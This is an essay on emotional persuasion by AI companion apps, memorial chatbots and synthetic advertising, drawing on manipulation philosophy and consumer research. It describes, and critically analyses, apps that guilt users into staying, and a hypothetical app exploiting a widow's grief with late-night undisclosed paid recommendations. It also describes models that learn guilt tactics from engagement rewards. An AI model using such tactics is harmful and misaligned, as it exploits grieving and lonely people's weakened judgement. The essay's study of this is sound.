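# Grief, Nostalgia and Attachment in Emotional Persuasion by AI

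## What are grief, nostalgia and attachment, and how do AI products touch them?

Emotional persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, buys or does by arousing or using a feeling. Advertisers, preachers and politicians practised it long before computers. Companies can now also do it with software that holds a conversation, copies a voice or makes a short film on request, and some sell that software to people who are lonely, bereaved or longing for the past. Companion apps are chatbots that their makers offer as a friend, partner or confidant. Memorial chatbots, also known as griefbots or deadbots, imitate a particular dead person. Synthetic advertising uses AI-generated images, voices, people or conversations.

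*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins with a user telling a companion app that it is time to head out. The app replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," which gives the user a reason to stay.

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had talked with a memorial chatbot for at least a month. One, a 40-year-old woman, had a bot that spoke as her late father. When its tone was wrong, she corrected it as she might have corrected him: "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another woman's bot, playing her grandmother, offered a hug and then apologised because it could only hug her "in emptiness", and the woman apologised in return.

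In a gentler example from advertising, the retailer Toys"R"Us released a short film in June 2024 made almost entirely with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It shows the company's founder, Charles Lazarus, as a small boy in his father's bicycle shop, dreaming of the toy store he will open and of Geoffrey, the giraffe many adults remember from its shops. The film uses Lazarus's childhood to remind viewers of their own.

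### Grief and continuing bonds

Grief is the response to a loss, most often the death of someone close. It includes yearning and sadness, sometimes guilt, anger or disbelief, and a gradual adjustment to life after the loss. For most people it eases without treatment, but a minority develop prolonged grief disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, allows this diagnosis in an adult only if the death happened at least a year ago, if intense yearning or preoccupation with the dead person has persisted nearly every day for the past month, and if at least three other symptoms are present, such as numbness, disbelief or avoidance of reminders. The World Health Organization's classification sets the time threshold at six months. Both also require that the grief exceed the norms of the person's culture.

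For much of the twentieth century, clinicians influenced by Freud held that mourners recover by withdrawing their feelings from the dead. In 1996, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that mourners can healthily keep an inner relationship with the dead, a view called continuing bonds. People commonly do this by talking at a graveside, keeping a jacket, or asking themselves what the dead person would have said. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) cites an estimate that nearly 96% of people keep some such bond.

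Defenders of memorial chatbots rely on that idea. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion app Character.AI, quotes a user who thought that talking to a bot of the dead was "not really very different" from talking at graves. But a mourner at a grave can only imagine a reply, drawing on memory, whereas a chatbot produces sentences the dead person never spoke. Li and Lan's interviewees came to mix some of this new material with their own recollections. The theory therefore supports the claim that keeping a bond is normal, but it doesn't establish whether keeping one through a chatbot is harmless.

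### Nostalgia

The physician Johannes Hofer coined the word "nostalgia" in 1688, from the Greek words for homecoming and pain, to name the homesickness he saw in Swiss people living abroad. Psychologists now use it for a milder feeling, a sentimental longing for one's past that is mostly pleasant but includes some loss. A typical nostalgic memory centres on the person remembering, along with a few people they loved, at an occasion such as a holiday or a family meal. In experiments from 2006 onwards, Tim Wildschut, Constantine Sedikides and their colleagues found that low mood and loneliness commonly trigger nostalgia, which gives companies that sell comfort some idea of when to approach people.

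Marketing scholars separate personal nostalgia, for things one remembers, from historical nostalgia, for a time before one was born. An image generator can evoke both. It can produce a 1950s street for viewers born later, and it could use a woman's family photographs to produce her childhood kitchen. Her nostalgia for the kitchen is close to grief, since someone she remembers there has probably died.

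### Attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a bond in which someone seeks closeness to a particular figure for comfort and is distressed by separation from it. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to partners, friends and pets.

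De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of attachment. The person tries to stay near the attachment figure (proximity maintenance) and turns to it for relief when upset (a safe haven). Its support gives the person the confidence to do other things (a secure base), and they feel sad and long for it when it is absent or lost (separation distress). Frequent use alone shows none of these markers, since many people open a weather app every morning but would not grieve if they lost it.

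The definition also ties attachment to grief, since in Bowlby's account separation distress becomes grief when the separation is permanent. It also suggests who might attach to a product, since people are more likely to form bonds with unusual targets, such as objects or celebrities, when the people close to them are unreliable. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment, though he concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

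He adds a second system, caregiving, which moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed. A chatbot can generate text that makes it seem hurt when a user leaves, whereas a blanket can be a safe haven but can't appear distressed.

### Parasocial relationships, and figures that reply

In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial relationship" for the bond that radio and television audiences formed with performers. Hosts chatted to the camera as if to a friend, and viewers came to feel that they knew them. The relationship was one-sided and controlled by the performer, and it could not develop mutually because the performer did not know that the particular viewer existed. Horton and Wohl's most extreme case was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which an unseen woman spoke to each listener as if to a lover.

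A companion app differs from this because it replies to what the user has just written and may keep a record of earlier conversations. Its replies therefore fit what the user has disclosed, including painful things. The Lonesome Gal could not tell when a listener was reaching for the dial, so she could not ask him to wait. De Freitas compares companions with other objects of attachment and lists reciprocity, constant availability and validation among the things that companions offer and celebrities do not. He bases this classification on argument rather than measurement.

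How much memory contributes is uncertain. In a month-long UK trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), giving the model access to a user's previous chats made no measurable difference to how engaging or likeable people found it. Kirk and colleagues, like many researchers, still call human-AI relationships parasocial. The word fits in that no person at the other end knows the user, but it can mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the user gets no response.

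### How the products earn money

Some companion apps, such as PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai and Character.AI, let people choose among many characters (PolyBuzz advertises over 20 million), while Replika and Flourish offer a single companion. De Freitas and colleagues examined these six apps and report that the apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. At the time of the study, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras.

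These sources of income give companies slightly different incentives. An app that carries advertisements can show more of them the longer a user stays. With a flat subscription, extra minutes bring in no revenue and add computing costs, so the company depends on renewals, and people renew subscriptions to apps they would miss. In-app purchases depend on the user being present and in the mood to buy. In all three cases, a user who feels close to the companion is worth more to the company than one who does not. The apps also lose many customers over time, according to De Freitas and colleagues, which gives their owners a particular reason to care about the moment when someone leaves.

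An incentive does not prove that a given company has acted on it, though. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a stated social purpose alongside profit, and De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast because they expected no manipulative goodbyes from it. Companies also have reasons to hold back, since a clinging chatbot can drive customers away or bring lawsuits. A clinging reply may not come from a business decision at all. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief exchanges, and that training alone may lead a model to flatter or befriend users. The effect on the person reading the reply may be the same, but the cause matters when deciding whom to blame or what to fix. Whether the reply is manipulative, in the sense of exploiting a weakness in someone's reasoning, is a separate question.

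Memorial chatbots and companion apps share some of their origins. Spitale and Germani trace memorial chatbots to 2016, when Eugenia Kuyda built one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Its code reportedly became the foundation of the companion app Replika. Around the same time, the journalist James Vlahos made a "Dadbot" from the stories of his terminally ill father, which grew into HereAfter AI, a service built on people's own recorded stories. Project December, which lets customers simulate anyone, became widely known in 2021 through Joshua Barbeau, who used it to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death.

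Prices vary widely. Chinese start-ups have sold a moving, speaking avatar made from one photograph for as little as ¥20, about three dollars. Text services charge a few dollars a session, and a custom video avatar can cost thousands. A company that takes a single payment gains little when a mourner keeps coming back, but one that charges by the session or month earns more. In a thought experiment about where that incentive could lead, Spitale and Germani describe a firm that builds an avatar of someone's grandfather without being asked, then offers access to it for $9.99 a month.

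Many mourners never use a memorial company. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Others recreate their dead on Character.AI, including the owner of a dog that "hardly barked".

Synthetic advertising doesn't require an emotional bond or a long session. An advertiser pays to have the material made and shown, and earns the money back if viewers buy or come to think better of the brand. AI mainly lowers the cost of production, so an advertiser can make many versions and fit them to different viewers. The platform that carries the advertisement earns money from viewers' attention. A companion app with advertisements combines the two businesses, because the relationship keeps the user in the app and the advertiser pays for that time.

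### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on how frequent the use must be to count. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and AI designed for companionship for 5%. Both figures are presumably shares of the people who had used AI this way, since 68% is more than the 33% who had done so at all.

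US estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship appear to conflict. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same February survey, reports that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. Yet *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

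Most of that gap comes from differing definitions. The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. Softer wording nearly doubles the share, with 38% of the group agreeing that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". About a third (31%) considered their chatbot a friend. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

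In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, which fits the British pattern. Linthicum and six colleagues from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic reasonably conclude in *AI Companions* (September 2026) that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it sells a general-purpose assistant and helped to organise the workshop behind the report, but this conclusion widens the responsibility of companies like itself. A rule or test that covered only companion apps would miss most of the behaviour it was meant for. The report leaves open whether AI companionship does more good than harm overall.

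Figures for children also depend on how the question is worded. In July 2025, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that half of Americans aged 13 to 17 were regular users. De Freitas notes that 12% in the same survey used companions for emotional or mental health support. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that chatbot use is now more common among children than adults, at about eight in ten against two thirds. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 53% of the children who used chatbots did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, or roughly 7% of all the children online. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial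 Intimacy* (2026), published the same day as its survey findings, looks beyond single harmful messages. For example, a child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with a friend may stop talking to the friend, even if none of the chatbot's replies breaks a rule.

Counts from the platforms run much higher and deserve more caution. De Freitas lists over 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika, without a common definition of a user. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that companion platforms receive between 46 and 91 million visits a month in the UK. Instagram's 67.3 million falls within that range. However, the estimate counts visits rather than people, and the average session worldwide lasts three and a half minutes.

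Most of the evidence for how widely memorial chatbots are used is anecdotal. Spitale and Germani relay the account of an engineer at the Chinese platform Weibo who had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead for the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival.

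## When does an emotional appeal become manipulation?

A companion app makes an emotional appeal when it responds to a user's goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell them. So does a charity when it describes a famine in detail, or a daughter when she asks her father to stop smoking because she is frightened for him. Few people would judge all three alike. Philosophers mostly agree on which tactics count as manipulation, including guilt trips, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). But they disagree about what these tactics have in common, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains.

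### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum emphasize concealment in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert when people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. It can cost them money, but Susser and colleagues consider the harm to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life, to be deeper. The account suits targeted advertising, since viewers rarely know why they saw a particular advertisement when they did.

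The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble explaining manipulation that the target can see. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels, although his tactic is obvious. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that someone who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so Janice either faced coercion or gave in to a bad reason. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the wrong person. If noticing an influence stops it from being manipulation, then whether a car salesman manipulates depends on how alert his customer is, and governments will be tempted to educate customers and leave salesmen alone.

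In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. He compares manipulation to adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to how much they matter for the decision. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

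The requirement of proportion matters most for grief. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping she will be too anxious to hold out. Her anxiety is a reasonable response to the possible layoffs, but it is irrelevant to whose family they should visit.

For Noggle, the ideal is whatever the influencer believes it to be, just as a statement is a lie when the speaker disbelieves it. A racist who sincerely tries to spread his fears is therefore not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. Janice's father would not count as a manipulator either, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate.

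Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) restates the view as the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. This lets him cover pressure as well as trickery. A man who gives in to nagging may hold no false belief, but he acts against his own better judgement (akrasia), which Noggle counts as a mistake. Noggle concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this explanation of pressure may not convince everyone.

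Barnhill's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes from a 2014 essay, adds the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically bad for her or likely to be bad for her in the circumstances. A critic using this definition has to consider how the listener fares as well as what the speaker was trying to do.

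Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for going along. Under this definition, parents are manipulating a child if they know the child has good reason to do something but pick whatever method gets it done fastest. A great many sellers are manipulators too. Klenk accepts this because he uses the word neutrally and treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question.

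His account comes with a test: would the influencer have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons? If so, the influence is manipulative. Klenk applies the test to notifications from the meditation app Headspace, asking whether its designers chose them to show users a reason to meditate or simply to raise engagement. (He prints "no" there as the incriminating answer, where his definition requires "yes".)

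### Why emotion is not itself the fault

The encyclopedia points out that defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses reason condemns too much if emotional appeals always bypass it. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell smokers nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct also works through feeling. Philosophers can avoid condemning such appeals by counting some emotional appeals as rational, but then they have to explain which ones.

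Noggle's answer depends on whether the speaker wants the listener to give something the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight uses a non-rational method but doesn't manipulate anyone. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker thought the suffering was irrelevant to the decision.

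Grief easily meets Noggle's conditions. A woman whose husband has died wanted him to live and knows he died, so her sadness rests on a true belief. It can also draw her attention to things that matter, such as the evenings she now spends alone. A friend who tells her, "You've lost the person you used to tell things to, so ring your sister," appeals to her grief, and the loss is a real reason to ring.

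The opposing worry is that strong feeling narrows deliberation whatever the speaker intends. Noggle quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who wrote that an emotion "limits the range of information that the organism will take into account" and the options among which it chooses. Noggle mostly treats this as a benefit, since fear of an approaching tornado ought to crowd out other thoughts. But even a sincere appeal that reaches a widow on a bad night could leave her considering only one option.

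If grief narrows the options a person considers, that is a good reason to be careful about timing and to leave a decision open until morning. It is a weaker reason to call a sincere speaker a manipulator, because grief can last for months and a rule against mentioning it would leave mourners with very little honest advice. The charge is stronger against someone who chooses a bad night *because* the mourner will consider fewer options then. How much grief narrows people's choices is an empirical question.

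### Coercion, deception and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged. It treats deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

Suppose a company sells a widow access to a simulation of her husband's voice. If it threatens to delete the voice unless she pays tonight, it is coercing her, or coming close. If it falsely tells her that a technical fault will erase the voice, it is deceiving her. If it lists the annual plan above the monthly one, it is nudging her. The hardest case for a theory of manipulation is when the company mentions how quiet her house must be just before showing the price. This may be none of these, since every statement could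 be true and every option still open.

Nudges can be manipulative, but philosophers disagree about when. For example, patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon tells them it has a 90% survival rate than if the surgeon says it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to phrase it one way or the other. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door. Similarly, a chatbot has to adopt some tone with a bereaved user, but that doesn't excuse a company for choosing the tone that sells the most.

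### Process harm and outcome harm

Building on a 2024 taxonomy by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can hurt people. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A guilt trip that a user ignores does only process harm, but if it leads her to buy a subscription she can't afford, it does both. Honest advice can also turn out badly, so a bad outcome doesn't prove manipulation.

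The distinction corresponds roughly to two moral objections in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025). The Kantian objection is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist objection is that it replaces a person's choices with those of an outsider who probably knows less about her life. The welfarist objection is somewhat weaker for companion apps, because an app that has stored a year of someone's confidences has much more information about her than most outsiders do. The Kantian objection would apply even if the app predicted perfectly what was good for her.

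Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm. Cohen (2025) denies that it is inherently bad, and would apply the word to small kindnesses such as quietly easing a nervous guest's insecurities. They disagree partly because they use the word differently. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" interchangeably with "harmful manipulation", while Cohen uses it much more broadly.

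In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) first ask whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong. They judge whether it is wrong partly by who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, how easily the user can reverse the decision and how much power the other side has. In their opening example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. A model with a hidden incentive to build dependence might present itself as the only place to turn, while one with a benign incentive might give supportive advice that leaves the user free.

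Process harm is easier to look for before release, because testers can read a model's messages without waiting to see how they affect people. But it is a poor proxy for outcomes, since both groups found that manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

### Five messages to a widow

Suppose Ruth, who is 67, lost her husband Daniel six weeks ago and talks to a companion app most evenings. Five possible messages from the app begin with the same words but continue differently: "Six weeks is no time at all after forty years. Of course the house feels too quiet."

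- **The sister:** At four in the afternoon, the app suggests that Ruth ring her sister Anne, who has offered to visit. The company gains nothing from the call.
- **The group:** Ruth has asked about bereavement groups. The app recommends a suitable one that costs £40 and tells her that the company earns a commission if she joins.
- **The group at 1 a.m.:** The app recommends the same group without mentioning the commission. It does so at one in the morning because the company's software has learned that Ruth is likeliest to pay when she can't sleep.
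- **The plea:** When Ruth types goodnight, the app asks her to stay and adds that leaving would be "one more goodbye". A line underneath explains that the company uses such messages to keep people in the app, where it earns money from advertisements.
- **The reproach:** At four in the afternoon, the app tells Ruth to ring Anne because Daniel would be ashamed of her for shutting her family out. The company gains nothing. Its staff don't think Ruth has anything to be ashamed of, but they use the line because it gets more people to ring, and they don't tell her so.

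The four accounts plausibly give these answers to whether each message is manipulative:

| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Faulty state against her interests | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister | No | No | No | No |
| The group | No | No | No | No |
| The group at 1 a.m. | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The plea | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The reproach | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

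All five messages appeal to Ruth's grief, but two are innocent on every account, so the appeal alone doesn't make a message manipulative. Profit doesn't either, since the company also profits from the recommendation that discloses its commission. The 1 a.m. message leaves out the commission, which bears on how far Ruth should trust the advice. Noggle treats deliberate omissions of this kind as manipulative, as when a charity doesn't say how much of each donation goes on salaries. Disclosing the commission would not fully fix the message, because Ruth still wouldn't know why it came when it did. Barnhill's account gives a less certain answer because the group might do Ruth good, although mistaking paid advice for neutral advice is typically bad for buyers.

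The hidden-influence account looks weakest when applied to the plea. The company has told Ruth what it is doing and why, so nothing important is hidden. Yet the message still uses Daniel's death to influence a decision about when to go to bed, much as Jack uses Jill's fear of losing her job. If disclosure were enough to make a message acceptable, the company could keep using guilt as long as it disclosed this in small print.

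Barnhill's definition could count the reproach as manipulation or not, because undeserved shame is typically bad for people but this time may lead to a conversation that Ruth needs. The other three accounts count it as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified overall, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. The company could have helped Ruth that way by sending the plain suggestion about Anne.

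According to Jongepier and Klenk in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Barnhill herself now doubts that arguing over the definition is the most useful thing philosophers can do. She suggests asking what concerns people when they call an influence manipulative, and whether that concern is justified. This approach suits Ruth's case because the unstated commission, the late hour, the guilt over logging off and the undeserved shame are separate faults, and a company could correct one while leaving the others.

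The table's verdict on the suggestion about Anne depends on why the app sends it. The suggestion passes Klenk's test if the app sends it because it gives Ruth a good reason to ring. If the software chose the same words only because they brought users back the next day, Klenk would call the message manipulative. Neither Ruth nor a tester reading the transcript could tell which reason applied.

### Can a model without intentions manipulate?

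Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead someone astray. If a language model has no intentions, by that definition it cannot manipulate Ruth, however skilfully it keeps her awake. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and content, then keeps whatever raises engagement. Such an algorithm could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

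Manipulation may not require conscious intention, even among people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this. Some philosophers prefer looser terms for machines. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest speaking *as if* machines could manipulate, even if they don't literally do so, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like".

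What the message is called matters less to Ruth than who should have prevented it. If a company instructs its model to discourage goodbyes, the intention is the company's and the model carries it out. Responsibility is harder to judge when the behaviour comes from training. If developers reward a model for long conversations, it may learn to use guilt because guilt works, even if nobody mentioned it. Klenk's test fits this case well, since training would have favoured the plea whether or not it gave Ruth any reason to stay. The developers also failed to check what they were rewarding, and the encyclopedia mentions such a lack of care as one possible basis for calling a system manipulative.

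Blame can still be hard to assign. In a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement resembles collective action, with no single person's intention behind it. A tactic may arise that way, but once a company has seen it in its own data, particular people decide whether to keep it.

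Klenk raises the broader possibility that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons at all, since most of them cannot grasp causality. He wrote this in 2021, and it no longer describes language models well, because they now routinely explain and compare reasons. Part of his concern still applies, since a model's ability to give reasons doesn't guarantee that reasons determine which message a user receives. But if every machine were careless by nature, the suggestion to ring Anne would be as manipulative as the plea to stay, and we could no longer use Klenk's account to choose between them.

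Effects are the least reliable substitute for intent. Ruth might join the openly recommended group and regret it, or read the plea and go straight to bed, so a single result reveals little about why the message took the form it did. A pattern across many users is better evidence. If people who receive the recommendation at 1 a.m. regularly cancel the next morning, and those who receive it in the afternoon don't, the company has good reason to think that the first group agreed because of the hour.

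## How do grief, loneliness and nostalgia change what people buy?

A company that messages a widow at one in the morning is counting on grief to make people more willing to pay. Years before companion apps existed, psychologists tested this idea with milder sadness, using film clips and highlighter pens.

### Sadness and willingness to pay

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) reports an experiment with 199 people, most of them students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each watched a four-minute clip. Some saw a boy's mentor die in *The Champ*, some saw a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, and the rest saw fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The sad and disgusted groups then wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had watched.

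In what looked like a separate study, half the participants owned a set of highlighters and named the price they would sell it for. The others chose between the highlighters and sums of cash from 50 cents to $14. One choice, picked at random, counted for real, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

Sad participants required more cash than the neutral group to give up the chance of getting the highlighters. *Misery is not Miserly* (Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, 2008) later put the difference at 30%. When selling the highlighters, sad participants accepted less than the neutral group did. Disgusted participants set lower prices in both roles. A bad mood that makes everything seem worse would explain the disgusted group's prices but not the sad group's. Lerner and colleagues proposed that sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, and that either acquiring or disposing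 of something can satisfy that wish. None of the participants guessed that the film might affect their prices.

Cryder and colleagues then asked people to spend their own money. They paid 33 participants $10 each, showed them either *The Champ* or the reef, and offered them an insulated water bottle. The sad group would pay $2.11 on average and the neutral group $0.56. The researchers also counted how often each person had used "I", "me", "my" and "myself" in a short essay written beforehand. Sadness raised the price only among people who wrote about themselves a lot. Cryder and colleagues suggest that sad, self-focused people feel diminished and value possessions as a way to restore their sense of self, though they concede that such people may value everything else more because they value themselves less.

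A companion app that asks a mourner how she is coping may prompt much the same kind of writing, but this parallel is a guess, because Cryder and colleagues measured self-focus without manipulating it. Their effect is also suspiciously large. Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations, was 1.41 among the 31 people left after two exclusions. Psychologists often count 0.8 as large.

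Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) found a smaller effect in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*. They showed 111 students either a sad clip from *Steel Magnolias* or a neutral one from *Blue Planet*, then had them choose between a water bottle and cash. The sad group valued the bottle at $6.42 and the neutral group at $5.35 (*d* = 0.40), which means a randomly chosen sad participant would value it more than a randomly chosen neutral one about 61% of the time. Half the students had buttered popcorn and a drink during the film. The researchers expected this to weaken the effect, but it made no detectable difference.

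Pooling this result with the 2004 experiment gave a *d* of 0.43, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.77. A more cautious method gave nearly the same estimate but fell just short of statistical significance. Garg and colleagues conclude that misery is "robustly" not miserly, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two experiments, especially as Lerner is an author of both. They also call for larger replications across several laboratories, which seems to better reflect how settled the question is.

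The effect doesn't extend to everything people might value. In *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) showed 298 people at a New Zealand university happy, sad or neutral films, then asked them to choose between imaginary beaches that differed in water quality, sediment, fish and the length of the drive. Sadness didn't significantly change how far people would travel for a better beach, which matched the result of a 2016 study with the same design. This counts against the broad claim that sad people will pay more for whatever they are offered, but it is not a failed replication of the highlighter experiment, because nobody paid for anything or took anything home.

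Sadness may also make people impatient. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber found that sad participants gave up more of a later payment to get some money immediately. With sad customers, a seller would therefore gain more from an offer that expires tonight than from a higher price.

### Bereaved customers and the Funeral Rule

There is much less research on bereaved buyers themselves, and most of it is qualitative. In *The Vulnerability of Those Grieving the Death of a Loved One* (1995), James Gentry and colleagues used interviews with bereaved people to argue that mourners are vulnerable consumers. Besides being distressed, a mourner may have to take over jobs the dead person used to do, such as dealing with the insurer or the garage, when she has little energy to learn them. Interviews like these can show how a bad purchase comes about, but not how much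 extra mourners pay because of their grief.

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted the Funeral Rule in 1982, and it took effect in 1984. It requires funeral directors to give an itemised price list to anyone who asks in person about arrangements, and to quote prices over the telephone. Customers may choose individual items instead of a package, though the director can add a basic services fee. Directors may not claim that the law requires embalming when it doesn't, or insist on a casket for a direct cremation. Since 1994 the rule has also barred them from charging a fee to handle a casket that the family bought elsewhere.

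The Commission based its case on the buyer's whole situation. Most people arrange very few funerals, have only days to do it, and are often too distressed to visit several firms and compare them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar conclusion in 2020 and in 2021 ordered funeral directors to display standard price lists. Neither regulator needed to show that sadness itself raises what people will pay, because inexperience and a deadline would justify a price list even for a calm customer.

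The American rule still allows a great deal of persuasion. A funeral director who has handed over the price list can still tell a customer that her mother always liked the best of everything. Of the problems raised in the accounts of manipulation, the rule addresses deception and hidden prices but barely touches misplaced guilt. It also suits a one-time purchase. A mourner who subscribes to a memorial chatbot is not under pressure from a burial date, but she has to decide each month whether to keep paying.

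### Loneliness, gadgets and brands

The best-known work on loneliness is about how people see objects, so it bears only indirectly on what they buy. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who lack human company compensate by treating other things as human. In three studies, they reported that lonely people attributed more humanlike qualities to gadgets or pets, or believed more strongly in religious agents such as God. They found this both in chronically lonely people and in people they had induced to feel lonely. They also reported that negative feelings in general did not have this effect.

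The gadget study had only 20 participants, according to John Protzko's peer review, which appears alongside Chambers (2022) in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) found the same association among 178 people, who rated devices such as an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. But *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) found weak or no support for it among 885 Americans. This study was a Registered Report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data.

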